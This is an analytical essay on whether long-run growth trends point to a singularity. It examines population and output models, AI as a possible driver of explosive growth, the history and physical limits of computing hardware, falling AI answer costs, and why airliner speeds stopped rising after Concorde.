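Kremer's model also explains why the pattern had to end. Because populations can grow only so fast, output began to rise faster than population as inventions came more quickly, and income per person rose. Extra income means more children survive in poor societies, but people in richer ones have fewer children, partly because higher wages make the time spent raising them more costly, and partly because parents invest more in each child's education. Demographers call the resulting shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. Population growth slowed because the feedback loop had made people rich enough to choose smaller families, not because food or space had run out.

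The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s. Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, puts the peak in 1963, at just over 2% a year, while Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts it in 1968, at 2.1%. The rate for 2026 is 0.83%. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues thought that halving the birth rate would hold the population steady. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, without the population control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat", but the population is still growing because people also live longer. The United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

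Yakovenko predicted a much earlier peak, of 8.23 billion in 2030, by altering the hyperbola to reach a maximum in the year of the singularity instead of going to infinity. The United Nations figure for July 2026 is already 8.30 billion. Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower, but a population still growing by 0.83% a year is unlikely to stop growing within four years. The new formula, fitted to the same curve, has thus predicted population little better than the old one.

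For most of history, extra output produced extra people, who produced extra ideas. After the demographic transition, extra output mostly made existing people richer. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this change to reconcile the acceleration of world growth over 10,000 years with the fact that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150.

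### Three readings of the long record

Growth in world output has not slowed as much as population growth, so output might still be following the older pattern. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tested this with estimates of world output from 10,000 BC ($1.6 billion) to 2019 ($74 trillion), in constant dollars. Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models the growth rate of output as roughly proportional to output raised to a power B. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, it follows the doomsday equation. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%, which is enough for output in the model to become infinite at a finite date.

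Roodman added random shocks to the equation, to represent events such as plagues or lucky inventions, and let each shock affect later growth. In one of twenty simulated histories, output goes to infinity by 3000 BC, while in others it has not done so by AD 5000. When the simulations start from output in 2019, the median date for output going to infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In this model, the probability that output never goes to infinity is about 1 in 10^69.

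That last number assumes that the equation is right, and Roodman's checks give reasons to doubt it. He fitted the model to the data before a given date and compared its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four figures since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. Growth thus accelerated faster in the nineteenth century than the earlier trend implied, and more slowly in recent decades. The equation also leaves out the demographic transition. It assumes that greater wealth speeds up growth today just as it did when wealth led to larger populations, and this is probably the best reason to distrust the date of 2047.

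Roodman does not expect infinite output, because the time new inventions take to spread is enough to rule it out. When he included natural resources that growth uses up in his model, output collapsed instead of exploding. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as three separate eras: hunting, farming and industry. In Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, world output grows exponentially within each era, and its growth rate rises only in the transitions between them. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson writes that the economy doubles about every 15 years, some sixty times faster than under farming, and is moving towards a doubling time of six years, which would be 150 times faster than under farming. Another jump by a factor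 of 150 would cut the doubling time from six years to about two weeks.

No era in Hanson's model contains a singularity. But if each era lasts a similar number of doublings, and each doubling takes a hundredth as long as in the era before, infinitely many eras fit into a finite time. The model therefore does not rule out a future explosion, although two past transitions provide little evidence about the size or date of a third.

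Choosing between a smooth hyperbola and a series of eras requires knowing whether growth sped up between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that the data are too poor to tell. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at newer archaeological estimates, including some from radiocarbon dating, and found that the better-grounded ones were weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. He thinks a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

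The apparent acceleration in early population growth depends on uncertain estimates. In Kremer's data, growth clearly accelerated, from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.061% a year between AD 1 and 1500. But if the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times his figure of 170 million, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and the acceleration disappears. An error of that size is quite possible. Kremer's figure is nearly twice what the 1960 formula gives for the same year, so the estimates available to von Foerster must have been much lower.

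Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel's post that throwing out these figures removes only one piece of evidence for acceleration. He argued that growth has clearly sped up since 1500, and that a model with three eras ought to fit better than it does because it has more adjustable numbers. Roodman commented that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth was proportional to output (B = 1), but that any B above zero produces a singularity. He agreed, though, that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes may all be over.

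Garfinkel is right about the period before 1500, and Yakovenko's separate fit for the years before 1700 is also evidence against fitting a single hyperbola to all of history. The acceleration in the following centuries is well documented, but one acceleration is not enough to tell whether others will follow. The mechanism behind it is a better guide to that than the shape of the curve.

### Labour that money can buy

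The loop that Kremer described broke at the link from output to population. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his essay *1960* (2019), suggests that AI could repair that link by turning money into researchers. If AI systems can do the work of human researchers, a richer economy can buy more computers, run more AI researchers on them, find more ideas and become richer still. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

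The demographic transition would not slow this version of the loop. Parents have fewer children as they grow richer, but companies would add AI workers as long as it was profitable, and a richer economy would have more to invest. Raising and educating a person also takes about two decades, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has a computer to run it on. Biology limits human population growth to about 25% a year, but the number of computers can grow faster.

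The argument holds only if AI replaces people in nearly all the work that research and production require. If some essential tasks still need people, the bottleneck becomes the number of people, which is growing ever more slowly. New ideas must also raise output faster than ideas become harder to find, the same condition that determines whether population growth accelerates in Kremer's model. Energy or raw materials could be the fixed input in an economy of machines, as land was in his model.

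Garfinkel's critique does not refute this mechanism, because the argument for it does not depend on how many people lived in 5000 BC, but it does remove a reason for confidence. If growth did not follow a hyperbola before 1700, there is no historical example of the loop running for thousands of years, and the case for AI has to rest on measurements of how much each round of research adds to the next.

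## Computer chips: one S-curve after another

Kurzweil's evidence is strongest for computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on a silicon chip would double every year. Ten years later he lengthened the doubling time to two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, Moore objected more than once to people calling his observation a law. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calls it "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

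Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, while Kurzweil tracks calculations per second for $1,000, a measure that also rises with better designs and cheaper manufacturing. His curve starts long before the first chip.

### Five technologies in a row

Kurzweil divides the history of computing into five technologies. The US Census of 1890 used electromechanical calculators, in which electric current moved mechanical counters. Relays, switches opened and closed by an electromagnet, replaced the counters, and codebreakers used relay machines in the Second World War. Vacuum tubes then replaced relays. A tube switches a current without moving parts, so it is far faster, but it runs hot and burns out. The television network CBS used a vacuum-tube computer to predict Eisenhower's election in 1952. Transistors did the same job as tubes but were small, solid and needed no heating.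 Engineers wired them together one by one for the computers of the first space launches. From about 1958, manufacturers made the transistors and their wiring together on a single chip.

Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve and that a new one takes over as the old one levels off. In his view, growth across the whole series stays exponential.

A steady pace of improvement requires each new technology to arrive on time. Suppose each one improves a thousandfold before it levels off, and a new one takes over every 20 years. A thousandfold improvement is ten doublings, so performance doubles every two years on average. If the next technology arrives 20 years late, the average doubling time rises to four years. The same happens if it arrives on time but improves only about thirtyfold, which is five doublings. One technology's S-curve gives no information about when the next will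 be ready.

So far, new technologies have arrived in time to keep progress going. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil said that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion in the latest year on his chart, after adjusting for inflation. He called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase, but the two figures give about 19 quadrillion. The smaller figure still means 54 doublings in about 84 years, through three changes of technology.

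Kurzweil expected the next change by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide. Moore's law would end, and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, would take over. Instead, manufacturers are still shrinking flat silicon circuits, though slowly. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates falls from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the spacing shrinks by the same proportion in both directions, a chip of the same size would hold only 1.6 times as many transistors.

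### The forecast for 2023

In 2001 Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. He equated this with one human brain, assuming 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second in each connection. In the 2024 interview he said matching the brain would take about a trillion calculations per second, 20,000 times fewer. We can therefore test his forecast of how many calculations $1,000 would buy, though the comparison with the brain is too loose to test.

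The 2024 figure of 135 billion per dollar comes to 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000, about 150 times less than he forecast. Prices of individual chips give a larger shortfall. Ho and colleagues report that the H100, an AI chip made by NVIDIA, sold for $30,000 in August 2023 and performed about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a price of $40,000 and a speed of 2.25 × 10^15 for its successor, the B200. They find that the price of a given speed falls by 30% a year, which gives the table's estimate for 2026.

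| | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 2 × 10^16 | Shortfall from 2 × 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's figure, given in 2024 | 1.35 × 10^14 | 150-fold | 1.5-fold |
| NVIDIA H100, 2023 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 600-fold | 6-fold |
| NVIDIA B200, 2025 | 5.6 × 10^13 | 360-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Price trend, 2026 | 7.9 × 10^13 | 250-fold | 2.5-fold |

The last column reflects a qualification in the 2001 essay. Kurzweil's figures for 2000 onwards count the simple calculations of a neural network, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor such as a Pentium. His forecast was therefore only 2 × 10^14 in ordinary calculations. That forecast came true about a year late on his own figures and should come true around 2029 on NVIDIA's prices. Without the 100-fold adjustment, it comes true in about 2034 or 2041.

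The allowance probably should not apply. Kurzweil expected specialised hardware to speed up neural calculations, and AI chips are that kind of hardware. They are fast because they multiply and add short numbers in bulk, which is what a neural network needs, so their operations already count as neural calculations. Dividing the forecast by 100 before comparing it with these chips would count the same advantage twice. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines, which did ordinary calculations, also gives about 1.1 × 10^16 for 2023 without the allowance.

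Two smaller adjustments work in his favour. The B200's operations are several times cheaper at its lowest precision than at 16 bits. American consumer prices also rose by about 70% between 2001 and 2023, so $1,000 in the essay was worth more than $1,000 today. Together these might reduce the shortfall to between 50-fold and 100-fold. The forecast was far closer than a linear extrapolation would have been, but still wrong by more than a decade.

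The error comes from assuming double-exponential growth. In Kurzweil's 2001 formula, the doubling time shrinks from 2.5 years in 1939 to 0.9 years in 2023. In 2024 he described his updated chart as an "absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means exponential growth with a constant doubling time, about 1.55 years. His data no longer show the acceleration that his model derived from ever-rising spending.

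This matters more for his later dates. He expected that around 2049, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^26 calculations per second, his estimate for all human brains combined. That will happen in about 2086 if the straight line continues, or in about 2106 at NVIDIA's rate of improvement.

### The cost of staying on the curve

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were better in almost every way. Engineers could lower the voltage in step with the size, a practice known as Dennard scaling. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage. If length, capacitance and voltage all fall by a factor of 1.4, the energy per switch falls by a factor of 2.8. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, each switching 1.4 times as often, and the chip produces no more heat than before:

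2 × 1.4 / 2.8 = 1

If the voltage stays the same, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of 1.4, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

Voltage stopped falling in step because transistors leak. A transistor that is switched off still lets some current through, and this leakage rises steeply as designers lower the voltage needed to switch it on. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that leakage grew from 0.01% of the power used for switching, when features were 1 micrometre across, to about 10% at 0.1 micrometres. Better transistor shapes have since reduced leakage, but chips still run at about 0.7 volts. Clock speeds levelled off at around 3 billion cycles per second. *A multimessenger view of galaxies and quasars from now to mid-century* (2018), an astronomy review, attributes this to heat.

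Manufacturers turned to processors that do several calculations at once. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how processors went from one core, or computing unit, to 16, 32 or more. Extra cores help only with tasks that programmers can divide up. The calculations in neural networks are very easy to divide, which is one reason graphics processors, originally built to draw many pixels at once, became the standard AI chips.

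These chips have improved faster than Moore's law. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find that 16-bit speed has doubled every 1.43 years since the mid-2000s. But prices also doubled about every five years, and power consumption about every 15. Speed per dollar therefore doubled every two years, close to the 1.9 years implied by Zheng and colleagues. The rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory, on which many AI tasks depend, has doubled only about every 3.3 years.

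Some recent gains cannot be repeated. Chipmakers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now 4 bits, each time getting more operations from the same circuitry. Only two halvings remain before a number has a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such gains can continue.

Research effort has had to grow as well. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose estimates for the whole economy appeared earlier, found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. That is growth of about 7% a year in effort, for about 35% a year in transistors (both compounded continuously). Jones's formula for steady growth then gives the returns to research:

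r = λ/β = g/n = 35% / 7% = 5

Each doubling of research effort thus produced about five doublings in transistor count, compared with 0.31 doublings for technology in the economy as a whole. Chip research has been exceptionally productive, but even there the pace depended on ever more researchers. With λ set to 1, a constant number of researchers would have needed about 15% longer for each doubling of transistor count than for the one before.

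Factories also add to the cost. In 2024 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC estimated its investment in three Arizona plants at more than $65 billion, an average of over $20 billion each. A company can recover that much only by selling enormous numbers of chips, so the pace of improvement now depends on how fast the market grows. In recent years, that growth has come from AI.

### The least energy a bit can cost

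Physics sets a limit that no budget can move. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information must release heat. Before erasure, a bit may be in either of two states, 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states have become one. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasure therefore lowers the entropy of the bit by

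k ln 2 − k ln 1 = k ln 2

Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, this takes an amount of heat equal to

E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, E comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Zheng and colleagues put the B200's energy use at 0.44 joules per trillion 16-bit operations, or 4.4 × 10^-13 joules each, which is about 150 million times Landauer's minimum. But *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) warns against comparing the two numbers directly, because each 16-bit operation involves many single-bit changes. Ho and colleagues estimate that multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes at least 30 transistor switches, and that this count grows with the square of the number of bits, which gives 480 switches for 16 bits. If each switch erases one bit, the gap shrinks to a factor of about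 320,000.

Real chips will stop improving well before that. Heat would randomly flip a transistor that stored only the minimum energy, so reliable operation takes ten to a hundred times more. Most of the energy in a modern chip probably goes into charging its wires, and their capacitance per centimetre has barely changed in 15 years. Ho and colleagues combined ranges for these quantities in a simulation. Their central estimate for the best possible conventional chip is 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100 and 130 times that of the B200.

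How many years remain depends on the rate of improvement. Zheng and colleagues find that the energy per operation falls by 31% a year, halving every 1.9 years. Ho and colleagues cite a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 2.7 years since 2000, compared with every 1.5 years before then. The most efficient supercomputers fit the slower rate. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), they went from 4.5 to 65 billion operations per second per watt between 2013 and 2023, doubling their efficiency every 2.6 years.

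| Limit | Gap from the B200 | Years at the faster rate | Years at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One erased bit per operation | 150 million | 51 | 73 |
| 480 erased bits per operation | 320,000 | 34 | 49 |
| Best conventional chip | 130 | 13 | 19 |

The B200 dates from 2024, so conventional chips would reach their limit between about 2037 and 2043. The estimate of the limit is uncertain by roughly a factor of five in either direction, but at these rates that would shift the dates by only four to six years.

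Electricity is still a minor expense. Ho and colleagues calculate that powering an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of its purchase price. But as hardware gets cheaper, energy takes up a larger share of the total, and once efficiency stops improving, computing can't cost less than the electricity it uses. Kurzweil's forecast for 2049 puts the price below any such limit. He predicts that $1,000 worth of hardware will perform 2 × 10^26 calculations per second. If each calculation erased just one bit at room temperature, that hardware would give off at least 570 kilowatts of heat.

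### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. Adding 2 and 3 to get 5 does so, because nobody can recover the original numbers from the answer, but flipping a bit between 0 and 1 does not, because flipping it again restores the original. As Lloyd explains, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run entirely on reversible steps. One building block for this takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. It can carry out every logical operation, and applying it twice undoes it.

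A reversible computer could in principle recover the energy it uses for each step. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), such computations have no known fundamental minimum energy use, and a 2012 processor design already saved 24% of its energy by recycling some of the charge in its clock circuit. Full reversibility is much harder. The circuits must move charge slowly to avoid wasting energy, so a computer needs more of them to do the same work in the same time. Reversible computing would therefore ease the energy limit but make the cost of hardware more important.

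Some heat would remain even then. Lloyd notes that correcting errors means erasing them, and Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, add that any system with finite memory must eventually erase something to make room.

Lloyd also derives a speed limit that applies even to reversible computers. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. If a one-kilogram computer could use all its mass as energy (E = mc²), its limit would be 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Such a machine would be a billion-degree plasma, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. For a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimates about 10^40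 operations per second. He calculated that the computers of his time were 250 years of Moore's law away from the 5.4 × 10^50 limit, and thought the law highly unlikely to last that long.

The expansion of the universe limits how much computing a whole civilisation can do. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the physicists Krauss and Starkman consider a civilisation that gathers energy from as far away as it can. Because the expansion is accelerating, distant matter eventually recedes too fast to reach, so the total energy is finite. The expansion also fills space with faint radiation that keeps every computer slightly above absolute zero, so processing each bit takes a minimum amount of energy. Dividing the total energy by that minimum gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future. Reaching that number from a single bit takes 399 doublings, or just under 600 years at 18 months each, and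 Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot last longer than that. These limits rule out endless exponential growth but allow centuries of it, whereas the limits of silicon are less than 20 years away.

### Cheaper answers from the same chips

The price of what AI systems do with those chips is falling much faster. The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this price fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

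On a logarithmic scale, that is six times as fast as the price of computing fell in the twentieth century. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives the rate for that comparison, with prices falling by a factor of 1.51 each year from 1940 to 2001. A more recent series would widen the difference. A 30% annual fall in hardware prices is a 1.43-fold improvement, which leaves a factor of about nine to explain.

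Software probably accounts for most of the fall in the cost of an AI model's answers. Hardware engineers make each operation cheaper, while programmers can reduce the number of operations an answer needs, for example by training a small model on the output of a large one or designing a network so that only part of it runs for each question. Nobody knows how few operations a given answer requires, and the early models evidently used far more than necessary. Software improvements also spread faster. A better chip needs a production line and a buyer willing to replace old equipment, whereas a company can take a few hours to copy a better model onto the chips it already owns.

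Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best freely available models that fit on a single consumer graphics chip trail the best models overall by a year or less. Someone who owns such a chip can therefore download a model that matches last year's leading systems.

Part of the fall in price is not technical progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year, attributes it to competition between sellers and to better hardware and algorithms. The first company to reach a new level of performance can charge extra until rivals catch up. This would explain why the price of a given level falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which makes the same score worth less in practice. Even if half of each year's fall, on a logarithmic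 scale, came from such causes, the remaining 3.6-fold improvement would still be far faster than hardware's.

The slowdown at each level of performance resembles an S-curve, and each new level starts another, much as new technologies did in Kurzweil's account of computing. But starting a new curve is getting more expensive. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch estimate that the cost of training the most advanced language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If developers could no longer afford larger training runs, existing abilities would keep getting cheaper for a while, but new ones would have to come from better methods alone.

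## Aircraft speed: a curve that stopped for economic reasons

Travel speed, like computing power, rose through a series of machines, each replacing the last as it stopped getting faster. But nothing has replaced the subsonic jet, and passengers cross the Atlantic no faster today than they did in 1970. This is not a physical limit, since astronauts have travelled more than forty times as fast as an airliner.

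### From the railway to the Moon

In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), the rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine reported that the top speed of trains rose from 10 miles per hour in 1830 to 128 in 1905, and that of aircraft from 30 in 1903 to about 500 in the late 1930s. In 1947 the American test pilot Chuck Yeager flew faster than sound, which travels at about 760 mph at sea level and 660 mph in the cold air where airliners cruise. Mach 1 is the local speed of sound, and Mach 2 is twice that. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at about 17,500 mph in 1961, and the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon in 1969 at 24,791 mph, a speed no crew has appreciably exceeded since.

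Airliners were always far slower. The figures in the table come from *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1980), part of a study for the US Congress.

| Airliner | Introduced | Seats | Cruising speed, mph | Seat-miles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Tri-Motor | 1926 | 12 | 115 | 1,380 |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 21 | 180 | 3,780 |
| Douglas DC-6 | 1948 | 58 | 300 | 17,400 |
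| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 122 | 525 | 64,050 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 405 | 575 | 232,875 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 90 | 1,300 | 117,000 |

Between 1926 and 1958, cruising speed rose by about 4.9% a year. If that growth had continued, airliners would now cruise at about 13,000 mph. Even a much more modest extrapolation proved too high. In the NASA report *Transonic Transport Study*, Williams (1972) extended the slow gains of the jet age and projected Mach 0.90 for 1985. The Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 still cruise at about Mach 0.85, much like the 747.

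Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, was the exception. AIN's *Tribute Concorde 1976-2003* (2003) observed that when Concorde retired in 2003, people had to settle for slower flight for the first time since 1903.

### Infinite speed by 1982

In 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew a chart of top speeds to persuade people that space flight was near. According to Stine, officers used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth for good, soon afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe escaped the Earth in January 1959.

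Stine extended the same curve. It bent upwards even on logarithmic paper, so speed was growing faster than exponentially, and he concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". This was a finite-time singularity, like the one that von Foerster and colleagues had published for population a year earlier. Top speed had indeed accelerated, rising by about 4% a year between 1905 and 1947 and by about 26% a year between 1947 and 1961. But in 1982, Space Shuttle astronauts were orbiting at about 17,500 mph, more slowly than the Apollo crews had travelled.

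Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would reach such speeds, but he inferred from the curve that a breakthrough had to be coming, probably within a few years. The Air Force's forecast had a better basis, because engineers were already developing long-range rockets in 1953. Stine applied his method to other trends too, and concluded that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. When Damien Broderick (1996) asked him about his failed forecasts, Stine replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

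Cautious forecasters had a poor record at the time, which made bold forecasts more believable. At the start of 1958, a forecast in *Look* magazine put the first trip to the Moon in the 1990s. In a 1967 passage quoted in *Conservatives*, F. H. Clauser complained that engineers always imagined a natural barrier that would level off progress in things like aircraft speed. He was right about their past errors, but airliner speed had already begun to level off.

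### What it costs to fly faster

At a fixed height, drag rises with the square of speed. Power is drag multiplied by speed, so it rises with the cube, and flying twice as fast takes eight times the power. Aircraft avoid most of this penalty by climbing. At twice the speed, the same wings can hold up the same weight in air a quarter as dense, where the drag is no greater than before. Power then only doubles, and because the trip takes half as long, the energy used per mile stays the same.

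The key number is the lift-to-drag ratio, L/D. In level flight lift equals weight, W, so the engines have to supply

thrust = W / (L/D)

power = W × speed / (L/D)

As long as the lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) stays constant, flying faster uses no more energy per mile. But near Mach 1 the ratio falls sharply. Air speeds up as it passes over the wing, so parts of the flow become supersonic before the aircraft does. This creates shock waves, which add a new kind of drag. Swept wings and a shaped fuselage delay this effect. Williams estimated that aircraft could avoid the extra drag up to about Mach 0.90 with an advanced wing, and 0.98 with a reshaped fuselage as well.

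*Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, gives a lift-to-drag ratio of about 20 for subsonic airliners and no more than about 9 for supersonic ones. Flying at Mach 2 instead of Mach 0.85 at the same weight therefore takes about 5.2 times the power and 2.2 times the energy per mile. Engines are about equally efficient at both speeds, so they do not offset the increase.

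The fuel penalty is larger still, because an aircraft also has to carry the fuel it will burn later. For a flight of distance R, the fuel burned per kilogram of aircraft that lands is

e^(R / (H × L/D)) − 1

H depends on the energy in the fuel and the efficiency of the engines, and is about 1,500 km for engines that turn 35% of that energy into useful work. Flying the 5,547 km from London to New York therefore burns 0.20 kg of fuel per kilogram of landing weight at an L/D of 20, and 0.51 kg, or 2.5 times as much, at an L/D of 9.

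Most of Concorde's loss in lift-to-drag ratio came around the speed of sound. *The Supersonic Conundrum* reports that the ratio stayed roughly level above Mach 1.2, so once designers had accepted that loss, it made sense to go much faster. Flying only slightly faster than sound raises cost by more than it raises speed. Williams estimated that an airliner's direct operating cost would be 1.05 cents per seat-mile at Mach 0.98 and 1.78 cents at Mach 1.15, or 70% more for 17% more speed. With the most favourable assumptions about drag, the cost was still 28% higher.

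### Concorde's accounts

PBS figures for fuel use, speed and people aboard imply that Concorde burned about 160 gallons per person between London and New York, compared with 58 for an early 747. That is 2.8 times as much, close to the ratio from the formula.

The difference in total cost was smaller. *Concorde operational history* gives estimates from the early 1970s of 4.5 cents per seat per nautical mile for Concorde, 3.04 for the 707 and 2.4 for the 747. To cover operating costs from London to New York, an airline therefore had to earn about $137 from each Concorde seat, but only $73 from each 747 seat. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that a faster aircraft makes more trips, so its purchase price and crew cost less per seat-mile, but speed does not save fuel. The rise in oil prices from 1973 therefore hurt Concorde more than its rivals.

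According to *Supersonic transport*, Concorde's designers had also expected to compete with aircraft the size of the 707, but the 747 carried about four times as many people. Concorde also flew too little to exploit its speed. According to Acoustics Today (2015), no Concorde flew more than 926 hours in a year, while subsonic long-haul aircraft flew 2,000 to 3,000. A 747 therefore supplied at least four times as many seat-miles a year.

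The developers hoped to sell more than 100 Concordes, but only 14 entered commercial service, all with British Airways and Air France. *Concorde History* reports that the 16 production aircraft cost £654 million to build, not including development, and that the British and French governments recovered £278 million. In the Los Angeles Times (1987), British Airways said its Concordes were making a profit after about five years of losses, while an airline analyst doubted they would be profitable if the accounts included all costs. Both may well have been right, since taxpayers had already paid much of the cost of the aircraft.

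Passengers will pay for speed, but only a limited amount. According to an analysis of past choices cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, business travellers would pay 2.6 times their hourly income to save an hour of flying, and other travellers 1.3 times. Concorde saved about four hours across the Atlantic, so someone earning $50 an hour would pay about $520 extra on business and $260 on holiday.

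Each further increase in speed also saves less time. Flying from London to New York takes 30 hours at the Tri-Motor's speed, 6.6 at the 707's and 2.7 at Concorde's. Doubling Concorde's speed would save only another 1.3 hours, and a faster aircraft doesn't shorten the time spent at airports. Amdahl's law applies here too. If a 6.6-hour flight comes with three hours on the ground, even an infinitely fast aircraft would make the journey only about three times as fast.

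### The sonic boom and the ban

A supersonic aircraft trails a cone of compressed air, and people on the ground hear a boom as the edge of the cone passes over them. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole route, over a strip that one critic in 1970 estimated at 40 to 60 miles wide.

In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance of sonic booms by exposing Oklahoma City to eight a day for six months. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that residents did not get used to them. The share who felt more than a little annoyed rose from 37% to 56%, and the share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%. The FAA received more than 5,000 damage claims.

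Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) says that researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and that the agency aimed to protect people on the ground rather than limit speed.

### Three ceilings

The physical, economic and regulatory ceilings on travel speed are far apart. The physical ceiling is the highest speed the laws of nature allow, the economic ceiling is the speed beyond which too few customers will pay the cost, and the regulatory ceiling is the highest speed the law allows.

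| Limit or example | Speed, mph | Multiple of the 747's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light (physical ceiling) | 671 million | 1.2 million |
| Apollo 10 | 24,791 | 43 |
| Low Earth orbit | 17,500 | 30 |
| Concorde | 1,300 | 2.3 |
| American limit since 1973 (regulatory ceiling) | about 660 | 1.15 |
| Boeing 747 (economic ceiling for most travellers) | 575 | 1 |

The speed of light rules out Stine's near-infinite speeds, but a more relevant limit for journeys on Earth is orbital speed, at which a vehicle gets halfway round the world in about 45 minutes. Airliners levelled off at a thirtieth of orbital speed.

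The economic and regulatory ceilings are harder to separate, because the ban also raised costs. It confined Concorde mostly to ocean routes, and a smaller market spreads the development cost over fewer aircraft. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, a 10% saving from better technology expands the market from 100 aircraft to 175, and with the larger production run, fares fall by 17% in total. By shrinking the market, the ban must have pushed fares up.

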